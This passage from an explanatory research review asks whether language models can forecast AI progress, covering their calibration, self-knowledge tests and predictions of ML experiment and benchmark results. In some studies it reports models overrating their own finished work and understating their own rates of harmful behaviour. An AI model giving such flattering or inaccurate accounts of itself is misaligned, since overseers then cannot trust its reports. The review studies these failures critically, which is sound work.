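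Estimates made before any work began tended to distinguish successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished fix, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix distracts the reviewing model from how hard the problem is. In one failed attempt to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand and correctly identified the main risk, but estimated 82% after seeing the code.

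Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered confidence by the same amount on good and bad fixes, so subtracting a constant from the model's confidence would have had the same benefit. For the other two models, confidence fell more on bad fixes, but again the difference could be due to chance.

Asking models from several companies doesn't solve the problem either. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

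### Newer models and harder tasks

The newest models that Barkan and colleagues tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were about a year old by October 2026. Later results are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared models' confidence with their accuracy on 200 questions and found large differences between Claude versions. Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.25 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.6. The one person who took the test scored about the same as Opus 4.6. So at least one recent model gives useful probabilities on this kind of question.

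Some recent models are still overconfident about longer tasks. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their chances of success before attempting two sets of tasks, which a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2, a leading open model, overestimated its success rates on the two sets by 13 and 15 percentage points. Two models small enough to run on a consumer device overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B, one of the small models, both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. All three models lowered their predictions on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

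Question difficulty probably explains much of the measured overconfidence. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared twelve models' ratings of their own ability with their accuracy on standard and hard questions. Relative to accuracy, all twelve models' ratings were higher on the hard questions. The model listed as GPT overestimated itself by less than one point on the standard set and by 43 points on the hard set. The model listed as Claude underestimated itself by 8 points on the standard set and overestimated itself by 17 points on the hard set.

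A model whose estimates barely change with difficulty will look overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an easy one. This may explain an odd result in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026). In preliminary experiments, models rebuilt existing programs from scratch and then rated their own work from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 passed 65% and 61% of the hidden tests on average and overrated themselves by about 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, also overrated itself, but Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, often by more than 10 points.

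Opus 5 may have become better at judging its work, but its score of 96.8% also left almost no room to overrate itself. A self-rating of 86 is too high for a program that passes 60% of the tests but too low for one that passes 97%. On one very large program, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both lowered their self-ratings to around 70, but their scores were below 15.

Questions about AI progress usually concern tasks that current models can't do reliably. Models are most likely to overestimate their abilities on these tasks, so good calibration on a general question set is weak evidence that a model can judge whether it can complete a month-long programming project.

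### How long will it take?

Models also misjudge how fast they work. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks, then timed them. GPT-5's median estimate was six times too long and GPT-4o's nearly four times. Two small open models underestimated their times, and their estimates had no significant relation to the actual times.

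A model has little basis for estimating how long it will take to do a task. Its training data includes a great deal about how long people take, but its own time depends on the computer running it, the load on that computer and the speed of any tools, and it normally has no information about these. Garikaparthi picked pairs of tasks in which the one labelled harder was quicker. GPT-5 identified the slower task in only 2 of 11 pairs, which suggests that it was judging by apparent difficulty.

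Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested current models on longer work. They asked GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to estimate how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks in programming, computer use and research. They then had the models do the tasks in separate runs without a time limit.

| Model | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too long | Typical error |
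|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 2.6 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3.8 times |

These errors are smaller than GPT-5's in Garikaparthi's test, but his tasks took seconds rather than minutes, so the comparison doesn't show that models have improved. The forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual times, so the newer models had some idea which tasks would take longer. They also weren't simply giving human working times. In an earlier experiment, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol estimated that a skilled person would need three to four times as long as the models themselves would.

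An average can make such forecasts look better than they are. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 how long they would take to rebuild programs, both forecast roughly an hour and a half for most of them. GPT-5.5 took under 18 minutes on average, so its forecasts were off by a factor of four. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts seemed well calibrated, but only because it happened to work at about the speed both models had assumed. Neither model could predict much about which programs would take longer.

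In these experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol overrated its finished programs and overestimated the time it needed to build them. So a model can be too optimistic about whether it will succeed and too pessimistic about how long it will take, even on the same kind of task.

### Models that rate their own contribution to AI research

Some published measures of AI progress depend on models' judgements about their own work. In September 2026, Anthropic presented its R&D Automation Index in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. The index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic cautions that it used its own models to make the ratings.

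The evidence on self-review gives some reason to worry about this. In Kaddour's study, models reviewing finished fixes put their average chance of success at 61% to 77%, when 22% to 35% had worked. These figures can't be used to correct the index, because judging whether work succeeded is different from judging who led it. It also isn't clear that models favour their own work. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own fixes 23 points higher than fixes by others, while Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's fixes 19 points higher than its own.

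A constant tendency to overrate Claude's role would make the 26% too high, but it couldn't by itself produce a rise from under 1%. If the raters or their instructions changed between February and August, that change could have caused part of the rise. The most direct check would be to have people who hadn't seen the models' ratings rate a random sample of the same work. Outsiders would need access to Anthropic's internal records to do this.

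### Overconfident about tasks, late about progress

Models overrate their chances on single tasks, yet AI forecasts have tended to date AI advances too late. Both can be true because a model's estimate for a task concerns its own chance of success today, while a timeline depends mostly on how fast future systems will improve. A model may expect too little from its successors, particularly if it has read nothing about the latest ones. It is a separate question whether a model has any insight into its own abilities beyond what an outsider could learn by watching it.

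The two errors can appear in the same forecast. Suppose the best systems have a 50% time horizon of 10 hours, and horizons double every four months. A model overestimates the current horizon at 20 hours and assumes the older doubling time of seven months. It forecasts that systems will reach 40 hours after one doubling, or seven months. They actually need two doublings, or eight months, so the forecast is one month too early. For 320 hours, it forecasts four doublings, or 28 months, but the true figure is five doublings, or 20 months, so the forecast is eight months too late. Overestimating the current horizon makes each forecast four months too early, but the outdated doubling time adds three months for every doubling after 20 hours, so forecasts for milestones beyond about 50 hours are too late.

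## Does being an AI give a model inside knowledge of AI?

A language model might have some inside knowledge of how language models work and where they fail, much as people can describe hunger partly because they have been hungry. This is plausible because the computation behind a model's answers happens inside the model, and some information about it could reach the text. Such knowledge might give the model an advantage over a human analyst in answering questions about AI.

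Philosophers call this kind of advantage privileged access. A language model has it if the model knows something about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioural evidence does not. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while other people have to look for signs. Privileged access could improve a forecast of AI progress only if models have it and can learn something about other AI systems from it.

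### A test for privileged access

A model can describe itself correctly without any privileged access. Researchers have asked models to report their own temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less probable words. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes work by Song and colleagues in which a different model, shown the same prompt and output, inferred the temperature just as well. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports a similar problem in experiments where models predict labels computed from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text matched the models' accuracy, so the models may have been using the text too.

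The standard test therefore compares two models:

1. Researchers run model A on many prompts and record what it does.
2. They train A on these records to answer questions about its own behaviour.
3. They train model B on the same records to answer the same questions about A.
4. They ask both models about A's behaviour on new prompts.

B can also learn from the records, so A shows evidence of privileged access only if it predicts itself more accurately than B does. Researchers also swap the roles, because A might be the better predictor in general. If each model predicts itself better than the other does, general ability can't explain both results.

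In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran this test on several models, including GPT-4o and a version of Llama with 70 billion weights. In a typical question, the model had to predict the second character of its own output if a user asked it to complete the sentence "Early in 1931, the". The models had to reply immediately, so they couldn't write out the completion first. Each model was trained on 30,000 examples and then tested on new kinds of prompt.

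Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After training, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. More data probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's predictions of Llama barely improved after the first 10,000 examples.

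Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour, so this result suggests that it wasn't just repeating memorised facts about itself.

The researchers propose that the model simulates itself. Asked for the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount", it may internally produce "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". A model could do this for a word or two but not for a whole essay, which fits the failures in the experiment. Even after training, models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length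 of a response.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a self-prediction advantage could also arise without introspection, because two models may differ in their training data or in which patterns they learn easily. Swapping the models' roles rules out the possibility that one model is better at everything, but each model might still find its own habits easiest to learn. The experiment with changed behaviour counts against this explanation without ruling it out.

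### Predicting right and wrong answers

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could predict whether an answer to an exam question would be correct, which is closer to a capability forecast than predicting second characters. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two models of similar size, to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

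When the predictor saw only the question, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness with 78.2% accuracy and Llama predicted its own with 77.6%. Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have done as well. AUROC is more informative here, but it also shows no advantage for Llama, which scored 0.747 compared with Qwen's 0.753.

When the predictor also saw Llama's answer, Qwen became more accurate than Llama, at 84.4% to 80.7%. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. A model that can answer a question correctly can detect another model's mistake, but the model that made the mistake may lack the knowledge to detect it.

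The same pattern appeared when five smaller models were compared without any extra training. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five models' correctness, but it predicted its own correctness less well than the other four models'. Training on other models' successes and failures also helped more than any inside knowledge. A copy of Qwen3-8B trained on the records of eight models predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness better than a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's own record, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835.

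### What agreement between models can hide

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests like this can miss privileged knowledge. If models A and B usually succeed and fail on the same questions, anything that predicts B's success also predicts A's fairly well. B can therefore predict A well even if A has private information about itself.

Ashuach and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on models' internal activity instead of asking the models for predictions. Each probe used the activity that a question produced in one model, before any answer, to predict whether a target model would answer correctly. The researchers compared probes that used the target model's own activity with probes that used another model's. The main tests covered three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems.

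Over all the questions, the target's own activity gave no reliable advantage. The two models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. The researchers then looked only at questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. On the factual questions among these, probes reading the target's own activity closed about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. They had no advantage on the maths problems.

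The factual advantage was close to zero in the network's early layers and grew in later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from the model retrieving, or failing to retrieve, a particular fact. Whether a model has memorised an obscure date depends on its own training, but a hard maths problem is hard for most models.

The advantage is too small to be of much practical use. With Qwen3-32B added to the comparison, the results on TriviaQA, one of the factual sets, imply that the models' own probes had an average AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.6 on the disputed questions. Limiting the test to these questions also puts the outside probes at a disadvantage, because a probe that uses B's chance of success as a stand-in for A's will tend to be wrong when the two models' results differ. Even an advantage of five percentage points on the 20% of questions where models disagree would raise overall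 accuracy by only one point.

A probe's success also doesn't show that the model can put the same information into words. Researchers trained the probes on internal activity, but a chatbot's user sees only the text it writes.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of behaviour, much of it from real user conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. They ran thousands of experiments like this to produce claims about whether a particular edit would change a model's behaviour, along with the measured results.

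They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 such claims about themselves, and separate copies on the same number about each other. They then tested the models on 1,497 new claims about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama. On both sets, the model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the model trained on its own. Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation and the proposed edit, did about as well as the trained models or slightly better.

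These results conflict with a study by Li and colleagues, who found a self-prediction advantage in the same two models. Their task was narrower, and involved predicting whether the model's answer would change if the researchers removed a hint from the prompt. Binder and colleagues had found no advantage on a similar task with other models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile. Alternatively, a model may have to learn the general patterns in its behaviour before private information can help, in which case a varied set of tasks would need more training data.

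Other recent evidence is also mixed. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage for self-prediction, although one pair of models showed an advantage on one task. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its decision helps an observer predict what it will do in a slightly different case. In all five model families, however, a model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other strong models.

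In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit, but for different reasons. The researchers then changed the employee's education and length of service, and the two models disagreed. GPT-5.2's explanation had correctly indicated how it would respond to the changes. This shows that explanations can contain information about the model that wrote them. But anyone who reads the explanation can use that information, and it covers only how that one model weighs the facts of a case.

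### Why the results differ

Two of these studies tested a version of Llama with 70 billion weights, so their results can be put side by side:

| Prediction about Llama | Llama's accuracy | Other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A property of its short output | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Whether it will change its answer when challenged | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |
| Whether it will answer correctly, from the question alone | 77.6% | 78.2% (Qwen2.5-72B) |
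| Whether its answer is correct, with the answer shown | 80.7% | 84.4% (Qwen2.5-72B) |

The most plausible explanation is that the tasks depend on different information. The second character of Llama's output depends on an arbitrary choice of words, which Llama can partly make while answering but GPT-4o can't, because it doesn't have Llama's weights. Whether an exam answer is correct depends on the subject matter and the question's difficulty, and another model can judge both. Factual recall falls in between, because models mostly learn the same facts but each has its own gaps.

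This explanation doesn't settle the conflict over hints, where studies of the same two models got different results. Most of the tests also used small or old models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

### From one model to another

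Even if every one of these studies had found privileged access, it would only cover a model's own current states, not other systems or future ones. A model asked about another company's system is like model B in the standard test, but usually without B's thousands of training examples. GPT-4o's 31.8% on Llama is therefore direct evidence of how much being a language model helps in predicting another one.

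A model has even less access to a future system, because that system's weights don't exist yet. When Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its self-predictions moved towards the new behaviour. If the model had privileged access, it was to the weights running at the time, and it had no such access to the next version before that version was trained.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models' statements about themselves are specific to them. They used nine evaluations of AI behaviour, including exam performance, giving in to users and breaking rules. The twelve test entries included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. They gave each model the exact test questions and asked it to predict its own results, such as its success rate in each exam subject. They then measured the correlation between predictions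 and results, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is none.

| Basis of the prediction | Average over nine evaluations | Exam performance only |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured results, averaged | 0.53 | 0.83 |

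Averaging several models' answers removes some noise, which gives the third row an advantage. A fairer comparison takes each model's answers separately, and these fit the model's own behaviour better than other models' behaviour by only 0.02. The three frontier models were better than the smaller ones at predicting how AI assistants in general behave, but no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

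Asking a model about itself also introduced a bias. Models gave lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The argument from similarity

The best argument that being an AI gives a model inside knowledge of AI is that AI models resemble one another. Developers build them in similar ways, train them on much of the same web text and use similar post-training. A model might therefore infer that if it has a certain weakness, other models probably have it too. People reason this way about one another all the time, and it often works.

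Models do resemble each other, especially in what is difficult for them. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the variation in a model's results is specific to that model. This share is 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between the model's results and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. For example, if r = 0.8 and c = 0.9, the share is about 0.21. For exam performance it was only about 0.04, meaning that largely the same subjects were hard for all the models. For following rules while using tools, it was as high as 0.97, so one model's behaviour there is almost no help in predicting another's.

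But an outside observer can make the argument from similarity without privileged access, and usually with better evidence. Its premises are that this model has a certain weakness and that models built in similar ways tend to share such weaknesses. The observer can establish the first by testing the model and the second by comparing test results across many models. In Blandfort and Pawar's exam results, the target model's scores correlated at 0.83 with other models' measured scores and at 0.43 with the target's own predictions.

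Privileged access could still help with the first premise if a test were too expensive or nobody had thought of it. If a model could accurately report an unmeasured weakness, forecasters could look for the same weakness in competing models. However, when Blandfort and Pawar gave models only a description of a situation, the correlation between the models' self-predictions and their behaviour was 0.04. Models also tend to overestimate their success on difficult tasks, which makes their reports less useful for finding weaknesses.

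Similarity between existing models is also little help in forecasting how much the next one will improve. Suppose today's model scores 40%, 60% and 80% in three subjects, and its successor scores 55%, 75% and 95%. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, but a forecaster couldn't predict the 15-point gain from that correlation.

This applies even to a successor from the same company, which may share most of its predecessor's training data and methods. Suppose a chatbot correctly reports that it loses track of its plans in month-long programming projects. The developer can confirm this by running the model on such projects. Whether the next version has the same problem depends on what the developer changes and how well the change works, which the current model can't learn by examining itself.

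## Can models predict the results of AI experiments and benchmarks?

The best models do clearly better than chance, and sometimes better than human experts, at predicting how well a change to an AI system will work, but their errors are still large. A model can make these predictions by reading the code, the proposed change and the test, without examining itself, and the result is often known within hours. If models did badly on these questions, there would be little reason to trust them on harder ones about AI.

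### Predicting what a code change will do

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) used eight tasks from MLE-bench, a collection of past machine-learning contests. The tasks ranged from estimating taxi fares to recognising dog breeds in photographs. For each task, they started with a working program that scored near the middle of the contest's leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the open model Kimi K3 each proposed four changes to that program, then two more changes to each of the four resulting programs, and wrote the code for every change.

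That makes 12 ideas per model and task, or 288 in total. To include plenty of failures, the researchers asked for half of the ideas to seem reasonable but make the score worse. They dropped 19 ideas because of failed runs or unusable predictions, leaving 269.

Five models then predicted the score each code change would produce. Each model received the task, the current program and its score, the idea, and the exact edits to the code. The contests use different scoring scales, so the researchers measured score changes in standard deviations, based on how widely the actual score changes on that task varied.

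For each model, they plotted predicted changes against actual changes and fitted a straight line. R² measures how closely the points follow the line, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect fit. It can be high even if every predicted change is too small, as long as the predicted changes are roughly proportional to the actual ones. The slope measures how fast predicted changes grow relative to actual ones, so a slope of 1 means they grow equally fast and a slope of 0.5 means predicted changes grow half as fast.

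| Model | R² | Slope | Direction right | Share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 36% |

When an idea improved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2. It was better at predicting the direction of the change, which it got right 82% of the time. Always predicting a worse score would have been right at most 57% of the time, because about 43% of the ideas improved the score.

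The last column estimates what a developer would gain by running only the idea that the model ranks first. If predictions and gains follow bell curves, that idea's gain over the average idea is, on average, √R² times the best idea's. For Opus 5.5, √0.49 is 0.70. So if the average idea changes nothing and the best one would add 10 points, Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea would add about 7 on average. A model that explains only half of the variation can therefore still save a lot of computing time.

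Accuracy varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on classifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on identifying leaves. Each task had only about 34 ideas, so a few extreme results can change these figures a lot. Even so, a user with a new task can't assume that the overall R² applies to it.

In a contest to predict which requests for free pizza would succeed, Fable 5.1 proposed telling the program whether the giver's username was known. A giver's name is presumably on record only if somebody gave, so this nearly reveals the answer. The score rose by 2.75 standard deviations. Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of 2.96, and Kimi K3 a fall of 0.54. On dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra proposed a stronger penalty on large weights as a change that should lower the score. Opus 5.5 agreed and predicted a fall of 1.29, but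 the score rose by 1.00.

More reasoning helped the three strongest models. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49, Fable 5.1's from 0.31 to 0.41 and GPT-6 Astra's from 0.28 to 0.38. More reasoning made little difference to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Giving the models a description of the data with some sample rows helped only Opus 5.5.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether models were too optimistic about their own ideas. They compared each model's predictions of its own ideas' results with the other four models' predictions for the same ideas, adjusting for each model's general optimism. Models were more optimistic about their own ideas by only 0.01 standard deviations, well within the margin of error. Writing the ideas gave no obvious advantage in accuracy either, since Opus 5.5 wrote none of them and predicted best.

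### Cautious predictions and biased ones

All five models had slopes below 1. Even an ideal forecaster with incomplete evidence would too, so the slopes don't establish Bansal and colleagues' conclusion that the models systematically underestimate the size of changes.

Suppose two influences decide an idea's effect. Each adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability, and the forecaster can see only one of them. If the visible influence is +1, the result will be either 2 or 0, so the best prediction is 1, the average of the two. But this means the prediction is always 1 when the result is 2, and −1 when the result is −2. The slope of predictions against results is therefore 0.5, even though no forecaster could do better with that evidence.

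An ideal forecaster's slope on this kind of plot equals its R². Such a forecaster's prediction p is always the average of the result y given the evidence, so Cov(p, y) = Var(p). The slope, Cov(p, y)/Var(y), and R², Cov(p, y)²/(Var(p)·Var(y)), therefore both equal Var(p)/Var(y).

All five models had slopes above their R², so their predictions were, if anything, too extreme. Dividing R² by the slope gives the average actual change for each standard deviation of predicted change, which is about 0.8 for Opus 5.5 (0.49/0.61) and about 0.6 for Kimi K3. If Opus 5.5 predicts that an idea will improve the score by 1 standard deviation, a developer should therefore expect an improvement of about 0.8. Large gains tend to be larger than predicted, but developers have to start from the prediction because they can't know in advance which gains will be large. The right correction also depends on the mix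 of ideas, and this collection was unusual because half of its ideas were supposed to fail.

### How much could anyone predict?

An R² of 0.49 is hard to judge without knowing what a perfect forecaster could reach. Training is partly random, so the same program can score differently from one run to the next, and Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) estimated this limit in *TasteVal*, a test of how well models design AI experiments. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments on four AI research tasks. For each experiment, the model saw its description and the earlier experiments in the same project with their scores. They divided each error by the project's typical change from one score to the next. On this measure, simply predicting the previous score again gave an average error of 0.61, and predicting the best score so far gave 0.56.

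Jaffe and Sherburn then reran 24 experiments nine times each. They estimated from the variation between reruns that even a forecaster who knew each experiment's true average score would have an error of 0.21. The best models had closed about half of the gap between an error of 0.61 and this limit. The models may be closer to the limit, because the estimate leaves out differences in how programmers might implement the same description. The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030, though that date depends on their choice of an S-shaped curve.

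Some of this skill needs no knowledge of AI. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs, with the settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. Their skill score is 0 for repeating the last value and 1 for a perfect forecast. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 on curves of training loss, which measures a model's prediction errors and usually falls smoothly. A curve-fitting program given no details of the experiment scored 0.62.

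Language models had a clearer advantage on the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its outputs. The best language model reached 0.43, compared with 0.13 for the best curve fitter. On runs uploaded by individual users, often with sparse records, every method lost most of its skill. None of the methods could reliably predict which runs would fail, which would be especially useful to a developer deciding whether to stop a run early.

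### Learning from similar experiments

The contest programs in Bansal's study are small, and the models had no records of earlier experiments on the same task. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such records help, using 2,653 experiments on training and running language models. It measured how well the predicted order of the ideas matched the actual order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Across five research settings, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records of other experiments from the same setting.

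In one of those settings, which included 13 models, the weakest model with records scored 0.64, slightly better than the strongest without them, at 0.62. Records also helped much more than extra reasoning did. Raising one model's reasoning effort from low to maximum improved its score from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it records at low effort improved it to 0.89.

A small model can also learn to make such predictions. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that was trained to predict the output of machine-learning programs and beat much larger models that were given only instructions. However, statistics about each task were enough to predict many of the scores, so an accurate prediction doesn't always require understanding the particular program. The trained model was weakest at predicting which programs would run out of time.

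Records of experiments in one setting can mislead predictions about another. In an example from Wang and colleagues, using a variant of Muon, a training algorithm, in a setting that already used Muon made the result worse by 0.036 on their scale. A simple program that averaged the results of similar past experiments had predicted an improvement, because such changes had usually helped in other settings. Claude Opus 5, without any records, had predicted a drop of 0.035. Overall, however, records from other settings helped Opus 5, raising its average score from 0.63 to 0.73 on a different group of five settings.

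A predictor can also lose its skill as research moves on. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to propose improvements to language models and rewarded it according to another model's predictions of their gains. As training continued, the proposals became less like the experiments in the predictor's records. With fixed records, the predictor eventually did worse than random. When the researchers regularly ran some of the most highly rated proposals and added the results to the records, the predictor kept most of its skill. Forecasts about new kinds of AI research have the same difficulty, because there are fewer similar experiments to base them on.

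### Benchmark scores from a description

Forecasters often want to predict a whole model's score on a test rather than the effect of one code change. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) collected 2,290 published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o and wrote a description of each test that left out its name and results. GPT-5 then predicted each score on a scale from 0 to 100.

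GPT-5's average error was 14.7 points on results from 2023 and 2024, and 14.8 on results from 2025, most of which came out after its training data ended. Always guessing the average score would have given errors of 21.4 and 23.0. GPT-5 was more accurate than this baseline, but an error of 15 points is often too large to tell whether a new model will beat its predecessor. GPT-5 was better at judging which of two parts of the same benchmark would be harder.

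Seven doctoral students who specialised in the field also predicted 20 scores each. Their average error was 19.6, only slightly better than the 21.7 for guessing the average. GPT-5 did better than the students on the same questions. This was a small pilot study, but it suggests the task is hard for people too.

Some of GPT-5's success could come from having seen the answers. Ordinary web search made about 70% of the papers containing the answers identifiable, so the researchers switched to a restricted search that excluded those papers. The restricted search reduced GPT-5's error only from 14.7 to 14.0. In a stricter test, GPT-5 predicted 79 results from newly released papers before search engines had indexed them. Its error was 15.0 without search and 14.1 with it, so its skill probably didn't come mainly from having seen the answers.

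Park and colleagues also studied the 100 largest prediction errors on tests scored by accuracy. In 34 of them, the prediction was too close to what random guessing would score. In 32, GPT-5 underestimated how mistakes build up when a problem takes several steps.

All the predictions concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which people had written about at length before GPT-5's training data ended. Good results on these older models therefore don't show that a chatbot can predict the scores of new ones, let alone when new models will reach a given score.

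### Which of two research ideas will win?

A simpler task is to choose the better of two ideas. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two competing methods from conference papers had done better on most of the benchmarks. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 older pairs of methods and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. This system was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without the extra training.

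Wen and colleagues showed each pair of ideas twice, with the order swapped, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the winner both times. Under this rule, a model that flipped a coin each time would score 25%, and a model that picked one idea at random and stuck to it in both orders would score 50%. The 52% score could therefore reflect some ability to predict the winner, partly hidden by answers that changed with the order, although Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing.

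To compare the system with people, the researchers had five specialists judge each of 45 pairs on language-model research.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Correct pairs out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained system | 64.4% | 29 |
| Best specialist on each topic | 60.0% | 27 |
| Majority of five specialists | 48.9% | 22 |

The system beat the majority by seven pairs but the best specialists by only two. The second comparison favours the specialists, because the researchers picked the best ones after seeing their results. But the specialists spent only about nine minutes on each answer, and might have done better with a day to read.

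Using published papers may also make the task easier, since authors usually publish a new method because it beat the old ones. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. They also tested the system on 33 pairs that each compared an unpublished idea with an existing method, and it got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

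*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) describes a similar test, built from 11,488 pairs of ideas on public leaderboards. After training on most of the pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters chose correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which did not have that training. An answer counted only if the model chose correctly with the two ideas in either order. But the training and test ideas came from the same period, so this test is less like forecasting than Wen's, in which the test pairs were newer than the training data.

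On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the trained models' best result was 49%, and GPT-5 scored 46%. GPT-5's score fell too, so the new pairs were probably harder, partly because the researchers hadn't removed near-ties. But the trained models also lost most of their advantage outside their own field. Models trained to give reasons didn't always give good ones. One version often justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent", even when the descriptions contained no dates.

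### From experiments to timelines

In all these tests, most of what a timeline forecaster has to predict was already decided. Bansal's models were given the exact code, the score to beat and a time limit of 15 minutes. Someone forecasting when AI will do a month of programming doesn't know how many experiments companies will have the money and computing power to run, or which ones they will choose, and some of those experiments will test ideas that nobody has had yet.

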